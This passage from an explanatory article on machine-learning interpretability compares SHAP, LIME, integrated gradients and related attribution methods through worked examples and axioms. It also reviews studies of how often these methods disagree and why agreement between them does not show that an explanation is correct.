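| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 |
| Text blocks | 0.933 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 |

Using more samples improved agreement, and using more segments reduced it. Adding ever finer grids to the text blocks lowered agreement to as little as 0.615, so well-chosen shapes do not compensate for having too many segments. The 4 × 4 grid was the most stable choice, but text blocks were more faithful. When segments were restored to a blank page in order of importance, the model's confidence recovered faster with text blocks than with the grid.

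*Inpainting Insights* (2026) found good agreement between runs on other images. It used ten runs on each of 100 images, with the superpixels held fixed. The rankings of the ten most important superpixels had an average concordance of 0.889, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

Patel (2026) ran LIME and Kernel SHAP repeatedly on a random forest that predicts income from 12 features, in a study of how binning affects explanations (*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*). The median rank correlation between runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for Kernel SHAP. Part of Kernel SHAP's advantage may come from extra computation, since it used about 60,000 model inputs (1,500 coalitions with 40 baseline rows each), while LIME used 5,000 samples.

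Patel also measured how well LIME's surrogate fitted the model near each input. The surrogate explained a median of 54.5% of the weighted variation in the model's output with raw values, and about 62% with the default bins. The better fit doesn't make the binned version a better estimate of the local slope, because its coefficients don't measure slope. Without bins, each coefficient is the change in output per standard deviation of the feature, so unlike a SHAP value, it can't be read as a share of the prediction.

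## How integrated gradients and other gradient methods differ from SHAP

SHAP and LIME need only the model's outputs. Gradient methods also need the slope of its output with respect to each feature, which neural-network software can compute for all features at once. Even for an image with 50,000 pixels, this takes only a few times as much computation as running the model once, which is the main practical attraction of these methods.

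The gradient of a model F at an input x is the list of its slopes, ∂F/∂x₁, …, ∂F/∂xₙ. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. In Example B, where h(a, b) = a·b², the slope is b² for a and 2ab for b. Both equal 4 at a = 1, b = 2.

### When the slope is zero

A feature can strongly affect a model's output and still have a gradient of zero at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature network that outputs x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, x raises the output from 0 to 1. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient gives x an attribution of zero. This violates a property they call sensitivity, which requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution.

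*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem saturation. As a black image is gradually brightened into the input image, an image classifier's score often rises steeply at first, then levels off long before the image reaches the input. The gradients at the input may then reveal little about what produced the score.

### Averaging slopes along a line

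Integrated gradients uses slopes from the whole way between the baseline and the input:

1. Choose a baseline x′.
2. Move from x′ to x in a straight line, changing all features together and in proportion.
3. Average each feature's slope over the line.
4. Multiply the average by the feature's total change, xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

If t is the fraction of the line covered so far, the attribution of feature i is

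IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

In the one-feature example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the change of 2 in x gives x an attribution of 1, the full rise in the output.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Along the line, the output changes at the rate Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ, and integrating this rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives F(x) − F(x′) = Σ IGᵢ.

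### Example B: the diagonal and the edges

In Example B, the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 2), so a = t and b = 2t. The slope for a is b² = 4t², which averages 4/3, and a changes by 1, so its attribution is 4/3. The slope for b is 2ab = 4t², which also averages 4/3, but b changes by 2, so its attribution is 8/3. The two attributions sum to 4, as do the SHAP values of 2 and 2 for the same baseline.

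The methods differ because SHAP uses the model's output only at the four corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 2), one for each coalition of features. One can picture this as moving along the edges between corners, changing one feature at a time. Integrated gradients instead follows the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 2), changing a and b together.

For a product of powers with a zero baseline, the exponents affect integrated gradients, which follows the diagonal from the baseline to the input, but not the Shapley value. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that integrated gradients divides the output in proportion to the exponents. In a·b², a gets a third and b gets two thirds. In x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, the first feature gets 100/101 of the output, while the Shapley value gives each feature half, a split the paper calls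 "naive".

That criticism holds only if the values between baseline and input are meaningful. Suppose b can only be 0 or 2. Then a·b² and 2ab give the same output for every input that can occur, and SHAP attributes 2 to a and 2 to b for both functions. Integrated gradients attributes 4/3 to a and 8/3 to b for the first function but 2 to each for the second, because the two functions differ at values of b between 0 and 2, which never occur.

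### Sharing the cost of a project

Sundararajan and colleagues point out that integrated gradients is the same as a cost-sharing method from economics that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974. In that setting, F is the cost of a project as a function of how much each participant demands, and the attributions are the participants' shares of that cost.

Splitting each feature's change into small equal steps and treating every step as a separate player shows the connection with the ordinary Shapley value. In a random order of many such players, the steps of different features mix about evenly, so the input stays close to the diagonal. In Example B, one step per feature gives the SHAP values of 2 and 2. Two steps per feature give 5/3 and 7/3, and ten give 1.4 and 2.6. As the steps shrink, the shares approach 4/3 and 8/3.

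### Axioms and the repaired uniqueness claim

Besides completeness, which implies sensitivity, integrated gradients has four properties that its inventors regard as desirable:

- Dummy: a feature on which the function does not depend gets zero.
- Linearity: the same property as for the Shapley value, but for weighted sums of models instead of games.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions.
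- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

SHAP with a single baseline also has all of these properties, so they give no reason to prefer either method. To argue for integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods, which add up slopes along a path from baseline to input, satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. They also claimed that the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can also satisfy these axioms.

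Researchers later found counterexamples to both claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain how to repair them. The first claim needs a further axiom: no attribution may be negative if moving any feature towards its input value never lowers the output. The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are those that average over paths along which no feature reverses direction. These include both integrated gradients and single-baseline SHAP.

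The second claim fails because symmetry preservation restricts the path only when two features share the same baseline value and the same input value. Otherwise the path can curve. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also require that changing units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, not affect the attributions. Among single paths that never reverse direction, only the straight line satisfies both this requirement and symmetry preservation.

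They also give characterisations that cover averages over paths, and these do separate integrated gradients from SHAP. One uses proportionality, which requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Suppose two investors put in 1 and 3, and the payout is the cube of the total, which is 64. Integrated gradients gives them 16 and 48, in proportion to what they invested, while the Shapley value gives them 19 and 45.

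Proportionality is easy to defend when all the features are in dollars, but much harder when one is a patient's age and another is a blood-pressure reading. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom seems more natural for cost sharing than for machine learning, and they think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists. As with SHAP's uniqueness theorem, the mathematics is sound once repaired, but how much it matters in practice depends on whether the user wants the axioms.

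### Example A and its two baselines

Example A is g(u, s) = 2us − u at u = −1, s = 0, where the output is 1. In its baseline data, u averages 0 and s is 0 and 1 equally often, which suggests (0, 0) or (0, 1) as a single baseline. The output is 0 at both.

From (0, 0), only u changes, so by completeness u gets 1 and s gets 0. From (0, 1), u falls from 0 to −1 while s falls from 1 to 0. The slope for u is 2s − 1, which goes from 1 to −1 and averages 0, so u gets 0. The slope for s is 2u, which averages −1, and s changes by −1, so s gets 1.

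Averaged over the two baselines, the attributions are ½ and ½, the same as SHAP's. They match because the function is multilinear, meaning that each term contains each feature at most to the first power. For such a function, integrated gradients splits every interaction equally among its features, as the Shapley value does, so the two methods agree for any single baseline and therefore for any average over baselines. Using u = 0 instead of the full range of u doesn't change the result here either, because the attributions change linearly with the baseline's value of u.

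The agreement disappears if the model uses s² instead of s. Since s is always 0 or 1, the new function 2us² − u gives the same output as the old one for every input that can occur, and its SHAP values are still ½ and ½. But integrated gradients from (0, 1) now gives ⅓ to u and ⅔ to s, and the average over the two baselines is ⅔ and ⅓. Integrated gradients depends on what a network computes for values of s between 0 and 1, which training data containing only 0s and 1s for s do not determine. This is a reason for caution when applying it to yes-or-no features.

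The plain gradient at the input is −1 for u and −2 for s, which sum to −3. Both values have the opposite sign to the SHAP values.

### The number of steps

Software approximates the integral by adding up slopes at a finite number of points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. The number of steps does not grow with the number of features, whereas permutation sampling needs about one model run per feature for each feature order it samples.

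The placement of the points also matters. In Example B, taking the slopes at the end of each of ten steps gives a total of 4.62 instead of 4, while taking them at the midpoints gives 3.99. Checking the total is therefore a useful test of numerical accuracy here, unlike for Kernel SHAP, although errors that cancel can still leave the total correct.

In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) tested the settings of integrated gradients on a language model that rates how goal-directed a text is. The numerical error levelled off at about 300 steps. Removing the highest-ranked words had almost the same effect with 50 steps as with 1,000, so a coarse integral may be enough to rank words even when it is too inaccurate for their individual scores. With 300 steps, integrated gradients took 0.45 seconds per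 short text, about ten times as long as DeepLIFT or GradientSHAP.

### The choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and produces an output near zero. A near-zero output alone is not enough, because tiny, carefully chosen changes to a photograph of a microscope can make the model's score for "elephant" zero. If the altered photograph were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope.

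A black image meets both conditions for many networks, but it gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, no matter how much the model relies on that pixel, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Wang and colleagues note that integrated gradients then fails to highlight the body of a black object. In tables, zero often has its own meaning, such as no previous loans. Expected gradients, a common remedy, averages the attributions over baselines drawn from the data. This makes the comparison more like that of marginal SHAP, but the two methods still differ when the model is not multilinear.

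In text, no word lies halfway between two others, so integrated gradients works on the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, and users add up the attributions within each word. Aghababaei and colleagues compared four baselines for these lists: all zeros, the average over the vocabulary, and the model's special markers for padding and for hidden words. The marker for hidden words gave the smallest numerical error in the integral but the worst results when they removed the highest-ranked words or kept only those words, so an accurate integral evidently doesn't guarantee a suitable baseline. The other three baselines performed about equally well.

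### Other paths

Any smooth path from baseline to input satisfies completeness, because the total depends only on the endpoints. The split between features depends on the path. The straight line tends to produce speckled heatmaps for images, so many researchers have looked for a better path. Blur integrated gradients starts from a heavily blurred image and sharpens it. Guided integrated gradients changes the pixels with the smallest slopes first, to avoid regions where the slopes are erratic. Sarpong and Commey point out that a path adapted to the slopes no longer preserves symmetry.

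Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, argue that the speckles arise because the straight line introduces fine texture at the same rate as large shapes. They use a standard matrix decomposition to split the difference between image and baseline into components, and add the largest ones first. The path depends on the image but not on the model, so the method keeps completeness, dummy and implementation invariance. They prove symmetry under rotations and reflections of the whole image, which is weaker than symmetry between individual pixels. They state that their optimality argument justifies how they build the path but does not guarantee that the result is faithful, and that the straight line has no such guarantee either.

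Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the straight-line path of integrated gradients but divide the change in the output at each step among the features using positive weights that grow with the squared slopes and sum to 1. Under tiny changes to the image, their attributions were on average about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method. On measures of whether the highest-ranked pixels affect the prediction, the average lead was only 0.44%.

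This method gains stability but gives some credit even to features the model ignores, because every weight is positive. For example, if a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), x₂ gets 42% of the output at the setting that worked well in the paper's experiments. Making the weights more equal increases stability further, but a heatmap that gave every pixel the same value would be perfectly stable without showing which pixels matter to the model.

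Their results also suggest that an adaptive path is not always better than a straight one. Guided integrated gradients, which uses an adaptive path, did worse than the straight-line path on all six networks in their main comparison when they deleted pixels in order of importance.

*GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) combines coalitions with gradient paths in one estimator, but its attributions don't satisfy completeness exactly when features interact. For a product of two features with a zero baseline, they sum to half of the output.

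### Models without usable slopes

Integrated gradients requires a function that is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere on the line from the baseline to the input. A decision tree that outputs 1 above a threshold and 0 below it has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, so adding up the slopes gives 0 even though the output changed by 1. SHAP handles this case.

Isolated kinks, which are common in neural networks, don't affect integrated gradients, but the method can be undefined when the line from baseline to input runs along a kink. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two features are equal at every point of the line, so neither slope is defined anywhere on it and integrated gradients has no value, whereas the Shapley values are ½ and ½.

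Software usually returns a number anyway. Many networks compute a maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If the software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, as is common, x₂ gets all the credit. Writing the same maximum as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives all the credit to x₁. Implementation invariance therefore fails in practice at such ties, although exact ties are rare with continuous data.

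### Five related methods

Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by the model's slope for that feature at the input. The result equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline if those slopes are representative of the whole line from the baseline to the input. This holds for a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added inside the network). It does not hold in Example B, where the attributions are 4 and 8, which have the same ratio as those of integrated gradients but three times the total.

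SmoothGrad averages slopes over noisy copies of the input, on the assumption that rapid variation of the slopes near the input is noise rather than something the user needs to know. Sarpong and Commey note that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. The average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model, and it cannot show whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

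DeepLIFT, the source of Deep SHAP's backward pass, replaces slopes with ratios of changes between baseline and input. This avoids flat regions and preserves the total, but it assumes that such ratios can be chained together like slopes, which is not true in general. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate the consequence with two networks that compute the same function:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

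At the input (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), both networks output 1. DeepLIFT's standard rule, Rescale, gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. This counterexample shows that Rescale is not implementation-invariant, although Sarpong and Commey's comparison lists it as such.

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, usually in proportion to their contributions, so that the total stays the same from layer to layer. The user must choose the division rule, and some rules assign attribution to features that have no effect. In ReLU networks without bias terms, one common rule reduces to gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that layer-wise relevance propagation also gives different attributions for the two networks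 above.

Grad-CAM explains image classifiers at a coarser scale. It takes the last convolutional layer's feature maps, weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The user enlarges the result to the size of the image. This assumes that positions in the last layer still correspond to positions in the image. Setting negative values to zero also removes the evidence against the class, and Fanale notes that it breaks linearity. The values generally do not sum to the prediction.

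### Examples A and B under each method

The table compares the methods on both examples. For LIME, it uses the on-off version without a penalty, with a kernel that halves a sample's weight for each absent feature. For SmoothGrad, it uses the signed version, with independent noise of variance σ² added to each feature. The table omits DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation because their results depend on how a network computes the two functions, and it omits Grad-CAM because that method needs an image. Attributions that satisfy completeness sum to 1 in Example A and 4 in Example B.

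| Method | A: u | A: s | A: total | B: a | B: b | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | ½ | ½ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| LIME | ⅔ | ⅔ | 4/3 | 8/3 | 8/3 | 16/3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4/3 | 8/3 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Expected gradients | ½ | ½ | 1 | 4/3 | 8/3 | 4 |
| Gradient | −1 | −2 | −3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
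| SmoothGrad | −1 | −2 | −3 | 4 + σ² | 4 | 8 + σ² |

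## How often the methods disagree

Different methods rarely give a feature the same number, as Examples A and B showed, and often the numbers aren't in the same units. A SHAP value is a share of a prediction, while a LIME coefficient can be a slope. Studies of disagreement therefore compare what a user would conclude about which features matter most, in what order and in which direction.

### Six measures of agreement

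For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues asked 25 data scientists what they count as a disagreement and used the answers to define six measures. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a risk score, and SHAP and the slope version of LIME explain it as follows, with features ranked by absolute value.

| Feature | SHAP value | SHAP rank | LIME coefficient | LIME rank |
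|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | +8 | 1 | +4 | 2 |
| Income | −6 | 2 | −5 | 1 |
| Loan amount | −3 | 3 | +3 | 3 |
| Age | +2 | 4 | +2 | 4 |

Four of the measures use only the k highest-ranked features, here k = 3:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k that both explanations include. Both include debt, income and loan amount, so it is 1.
- Sign agreement also requires the same sign. Loan amount fails, which leaves ⅔.
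- Rank agreement requires the same position instead of the same sign. Only loan amount qualifies, so it is ⅓.
- Signed rank agreement requires both, and here it is 0.

The other two measures compare complete orderings. Spearman's rank correlation ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones, and is 0.8 here. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order, which is five out of six here.

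The same two explanations thus score anywhere from 0 to 1. The scores also depend on the number of features. For the top k features in two random rankings of n features, feature agreement averages k/n and rank agreement averages 1/n. For the top five of seven features, feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, because any two such lists share at least three features.

### Six methods on tables, text and images

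The 25 data scientists interviewed all worked for technology or financial companies in the United States. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the raw values of different methods were not comparable.

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on four datasets. They used enough samples for the attributions to stabilize, and they computed exact Shapley values on the dataset with the fewest features. Random variation therefore explains little of what they found.

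Two of the datasets were tables: COMPAS, with seven features of criminal defendants, and German Credit, with twenty features of loan applicants. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least some defendants. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two groups agreed poorly with each other. This held even for logistic regression, whose formula is easy to read, because there the first group gives slopes and the second multiplies those slopes by how far each feature is from its baseline. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has more features to rank.

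For the text data, a recurrent neural network sorted news items by topic. Among the top 11 words, a quarter of the average item's length, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. That is very low, though random orderings of 44 words would average only about 0.02. Gradient methods agreed better with each other than with LIME or Kernel SHAP.

On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, rank agreement of 0.85 and sign agreement of 0.92. Both methods switched the same regions on and off, and there were usually few regions to rank because they came from maps that outline whole objects. For the same network and photographs, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 over individual pixels. The contrast between text and image regions therefore reflects the number of features and whether the methods treat them alike more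 than it reflects a difference between words and pictures.

Later summaries tend to reduce these results to one number. Sarpong and Commey, for example, cite a median rank correlation below 0.5 across all methods and tasks. Krishna and colleagues give no overall median, and a single figure would hide the range from 0.001 to 0.90.

### How practitioners chose

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. In 68% of their answers, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This figure may understate the disagreement, because according to the paper's appendix the examples were the ones on which each pair of methods had its highest rank correlation.

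Participants who saw a disagreement could pick one of the methods or answer "it depends", and they answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in only 7.0%. Their most common reasons for choosing a method were that it had better theory or a newer paper behind it (33%), that its explanation fitted their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

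Choosing by intuition is the most worrying of these because people use attributions partly to find out whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as a patient's ID number. Anyone who prefers the explanation that looks sensible will tend to discard the one that shows this fault.

The study's most quoted figure is that 86% of practitioners either relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements. This figure comes from the 14 participants who reported meeting disagreements in their own work, which is too few to support a precise percentage. Seven of them had personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no answer. Only two proposed testing the explanations by measuring their faithfulness.

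### The number of top features

*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) reports nearly the opposite pattern on text. The model, DistilBERT, classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Partition SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with nested groups of words, agreed most with LIME, especially on the top few words. Every pair of methods that included integrated gradients or gradient times input was among those that agreed least.

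The two studies used different networks, tasks and versions of SHAP, so neither ranking of method pairs can be assumed to hold generally. They also measured agreement differently. Kamp and colleagues take every word that appears in at least one method's top k, calculate the share of methods that selected it, and average these shares. For two methods with m words in common, the result is k/(2k − m), which is 0.5 when they share no words. A score of 0.6 on this scale therefore means much less overlap than a feature agreement of 0.6.

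The choice of k affects both measures. The sentence pairs averaged 21 tokens, so two random top-4 lists would share 19% of their entries on average, and two random top-10 lists 48%. Agreement on which features are in the list reaches 1 when k covers the whole input. Rank agreement can fall as k grows, as it did on COMPAS, because positions further down the list matched less often. A study that reports agreement for a single k may unintentionally use one that makes agreement look high.

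Kamp and colleagues suggest letting k, the number of words selected, vary with the sentence and the method. Their rule selects each word whose attribution is higher than both neighbours' and above the sentence average. This changes which words a user sees but leaves the attributions the same. The rule selected about 4.5 words for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients, while human annotators had highlighted about 4. Integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed more with the other methods under this rule, mainly compared with small fixed values of k, but there was no gain over a fixed k above 5.

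*Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) found that methods agreed more on text summarisation when they explained an article segment by segment. Agreement should rise somewhat anyway when each method chooses words from a shorter text.

### Putting age into bins

A routine change to the data can also change a single method's explanations. Patel tested this with the random forest that predicts income from 12 features, keeping the trained forest fixed but replacing the person's age with the midpoint of an age bin before each prediction. The six conditions used three, five or ten bins, with either equal widths or equal numbers of people. In every condition, Patel used Kernel SHAP and LIME to explain the predictions for the same 120 people.

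Both methods use random samples, so Patel first reran each one on the unchanged data with different seeds. The typical change in age's attribution between these runs is the method's noise floor. The table shows the change from binning as a multiple of this noise floor.

| Bins | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.1 |
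| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.2 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 |

Binning changed Kernel SHAP's attributions by more than the method's noise floor in all six conditions, and LIME's by more than its floor in only the two conditions with three bins. This is partly because LIME's noise floor was about six times as high. But as a share of all attributions, SHAP's change was also 3 to 14 times LIME's, while LIME varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP between runs. Binning may still have affected LIME in the other four conditions, but a user comparing two single runs could not tell the effect from chance.

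LIME's explanations changed less than Kernel SHAP's when ages were binned, but this does not show that LIME is more robust. With three bins holding equal numbers of people, everyone aged 44 to 90 is assigned the age 67. Patel proves that Kernel SHAP then gives exactly the values it would give the original model for a 67-year-old, with the ages in the baseline data binned too, so a 45-year-old's explanation should change. Patel offers three possible reasons why LIME's changed less, which the experiment cannot separate. SHAP values must add up to the new prediction, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb a shift. LIME also fits a straight line across the steps that binning creates, which may smooth them away. Finally, LIME's noise may hide an effect.

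The order of the features hardly changed. The median rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.979 for both methods, and the median overlap of the top three features was 100%. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but 45% to 94%, depending on the condition, had an unusually large change in SHAP's attribution of age with no change of class. This would matter to a user who tells an applicant how much age counted, but not to one who only wants to know the top three features. These figures come from one feature, one dataset and one forest.

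### Different questions, different settings and noise

In the loan example, both explanations can be exactly right even though they disagree on the sign of the loan amount and on which feature comes first. Suppose the model is linear and LIME's coefficients are its slopes per standard deviation. The applicant's debt is 2 standard deviations above average, income 1.2 above, loan amount 1 below and age 1 above. Multiplying each slope by the feature's distance from average gives SHAP values of +8, −6, −3 and +2. A larger loan would raise the risk, but this applicant's loan is smaller than average, so it lowers the score. More computation won't make the numbers match, because LIME's coefficients measure how the score changes with each feature, while SHAP values measure how far each feature moves this applicant's score from the average.

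Averaging does not help either, because the mean of −3 and +3 is 0, which would suggest that the loan amount is irrelevant. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, rescaled and averaged SHAP and LIME attributions for a credit model, then used a small language model to put the result into prose. In one case they checked, the language model reversed the sign of three factors, writing that they raised the applicant's risk when the attributions had them lowering it. Across the whole dataset, SHAP and LIME shared 8 of their top 10 features out of 17, where chance would give about 6. The reported Kendall's tau between their orderings was 0.43, which means that they put about 71% of feature pairs in the same order. This was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

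Other disagreements come from settings. Two SHAP analyses can differ because one uses the marginal value function and the other the conditional one, and two LIME analyses can differ because they use different bins or kernel widths. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) studies such differences within single methods for a model that detects floods in radar images. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how methods treat absent features and interactions, and looks for regions of the data where explanations agree. In Example A, the inputs with the switch off form such a region. The function there is −u, so SHAP and integrated gradients both give u all the credit. The comparison is narrower, however, because the baseline then contains only inputs with the switch off.

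When the question and the settings are the same, any remaining disagreement is noise. In *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), two sampling algorithms for the same Shapley values ranked database columns almost identically on most tasks, with clear differences on only a few. Small errors can still change the ranking when features have similar attributions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that repeated runs of Kernel SHAP could list different top features even when the attributions had barely changed. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reports that SHAP was generally more stable than LIME, as in Patel's experiment.

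Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then comparing value functions and baselines, and then measuring each method's error against a run with many more samples. A difference counts as a real disagreement between methods only if it remains after these checks. By that standard, much of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues found came from methods measuring different things, though a practitioner with two conflicting charts still has to know what each one measures.

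Explanations also vary with the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of different models that made the same prediction. In 76.8% of pairs, at least one of the top three features differed. On census data, for instance, a person's sex could be among the top three for logistic regression but not for a tree-based model, so a fairness audit could reach opposite conclusions depending on which model a company had trained. Both explanations may be faithful, each to its own model.

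### Why agreement does not show correctness

Methods can agree because they share an assumption. LIME and marginal SHAP both run the model on unrealistic combinations of features, so if the model behaves oddly on those combinations, both methods may mislead in the same way.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared how well attribution methods agree with each other and with measured effects inside a language model, GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many simpler signals, and trained small classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these signals. For a small neural network with 116 signals as its features, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other. Xie and Al-Moubayed then strengthened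 each signal inside GPT-2 and measured how far this shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The attributions had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of this shift and no reliable correlation with its direction.

With a linear classifier, the three methods gave identical attributions, as the mathematics requires, but the correlation between these attributions and the size of the intervention's effect on GPT-2 was only 0.26. The attributions were exact for the classifier, but the classifier evidently relied on the signals differently from GPT-2. The methods' agreement would therefore have been misleading as evidence about GPT-2.

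*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero et al., 2026) compared the top 20 tokens from five methods, including SHAP and LIME, for a language model that sorted medical abstracts into five categories. The methods agreed well in clearly defined categories, where the model was accurate, and much less in ambiguous ones. Low agreement might therefore be a sign that a prediction needs checking, even if high agreement doesn't mean the explanation is correct.

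### Training models whose explanations agree

One can train a model so that the choice between explanations matters less. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets both to predict correctly and to produce gradient attributions that correlate with their integrated gradients, in values and in ranks. A weight sets how much the correlation counts.

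On housing data, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87% to 96%. It also rose for methods not used in training, from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on electricity data, and the networks still beat a linear model on all three datasets.

A network trained to make explanation methods agree could in principle do so by making every explanation equally uninformative. To check, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features with no predictive value. On the electricity data, at least one of these features appeared in LIME's top five for 11.8% of inputs after ordinary training and 9.1% after training for agreement, compared with over 98% for a random ranking. This rules out equally uninformative explanations, but not subtler failures, such as wrong credit among the features that do matter.

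The networks also became more nearly linear, which removes some of the curvature and interactions that the methods handle differently. But agreement barely improved when Schwarzschild and colleagues instead made networks more linear with a standard penalty on large weights. One possible reason is that slopes and contributions can rank features differently even in a perfectly linear model, as they do in the loan example.

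Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that agreement alone does not make a model easier to interpret, and they did not test whether people make better decisions with such models. The training produces a new model, so it cannot settle a dispute about one already in use. It also weakens agreement as evidence, because two methods no longer provide independent checks once a network has been trained to make them agree. The practical benefit is narrower. A company that must give customers reasons can make those reasons depend less on which software it picked, if it accepts a slightly less accurate model.

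## What attributions reveal about model behaviour

Even if all attribution methods agreed, a user would still have to decide what to conclude about the model from the attributions. A feature with a large attribution may not strongly affect the output, a feature with an attribution of zero may still affect it, and raising a feature with a positive attribution may not raise the output. Earlier examples showed each of these cases. In Example A, u has a SHAP value of +½, but raising u slightly lowers the output.

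Researchers do use feature attributions to draw conclusions about model behaviour. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. They prove that, without further knowledge of the model, such conclusions can be no more reliable than guesses.

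### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat interpreting an attribution as a statistical test. The user picks a feature, a neighbourhood around its value in the input, and two rival claims about the model in that neighbourhood, for example that its output rises with income or that it falls. The user then decides from the attributions alone whether to reject the first claim. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second claim is true. Each is the worst-case probability among all models that fit the relevant claim.

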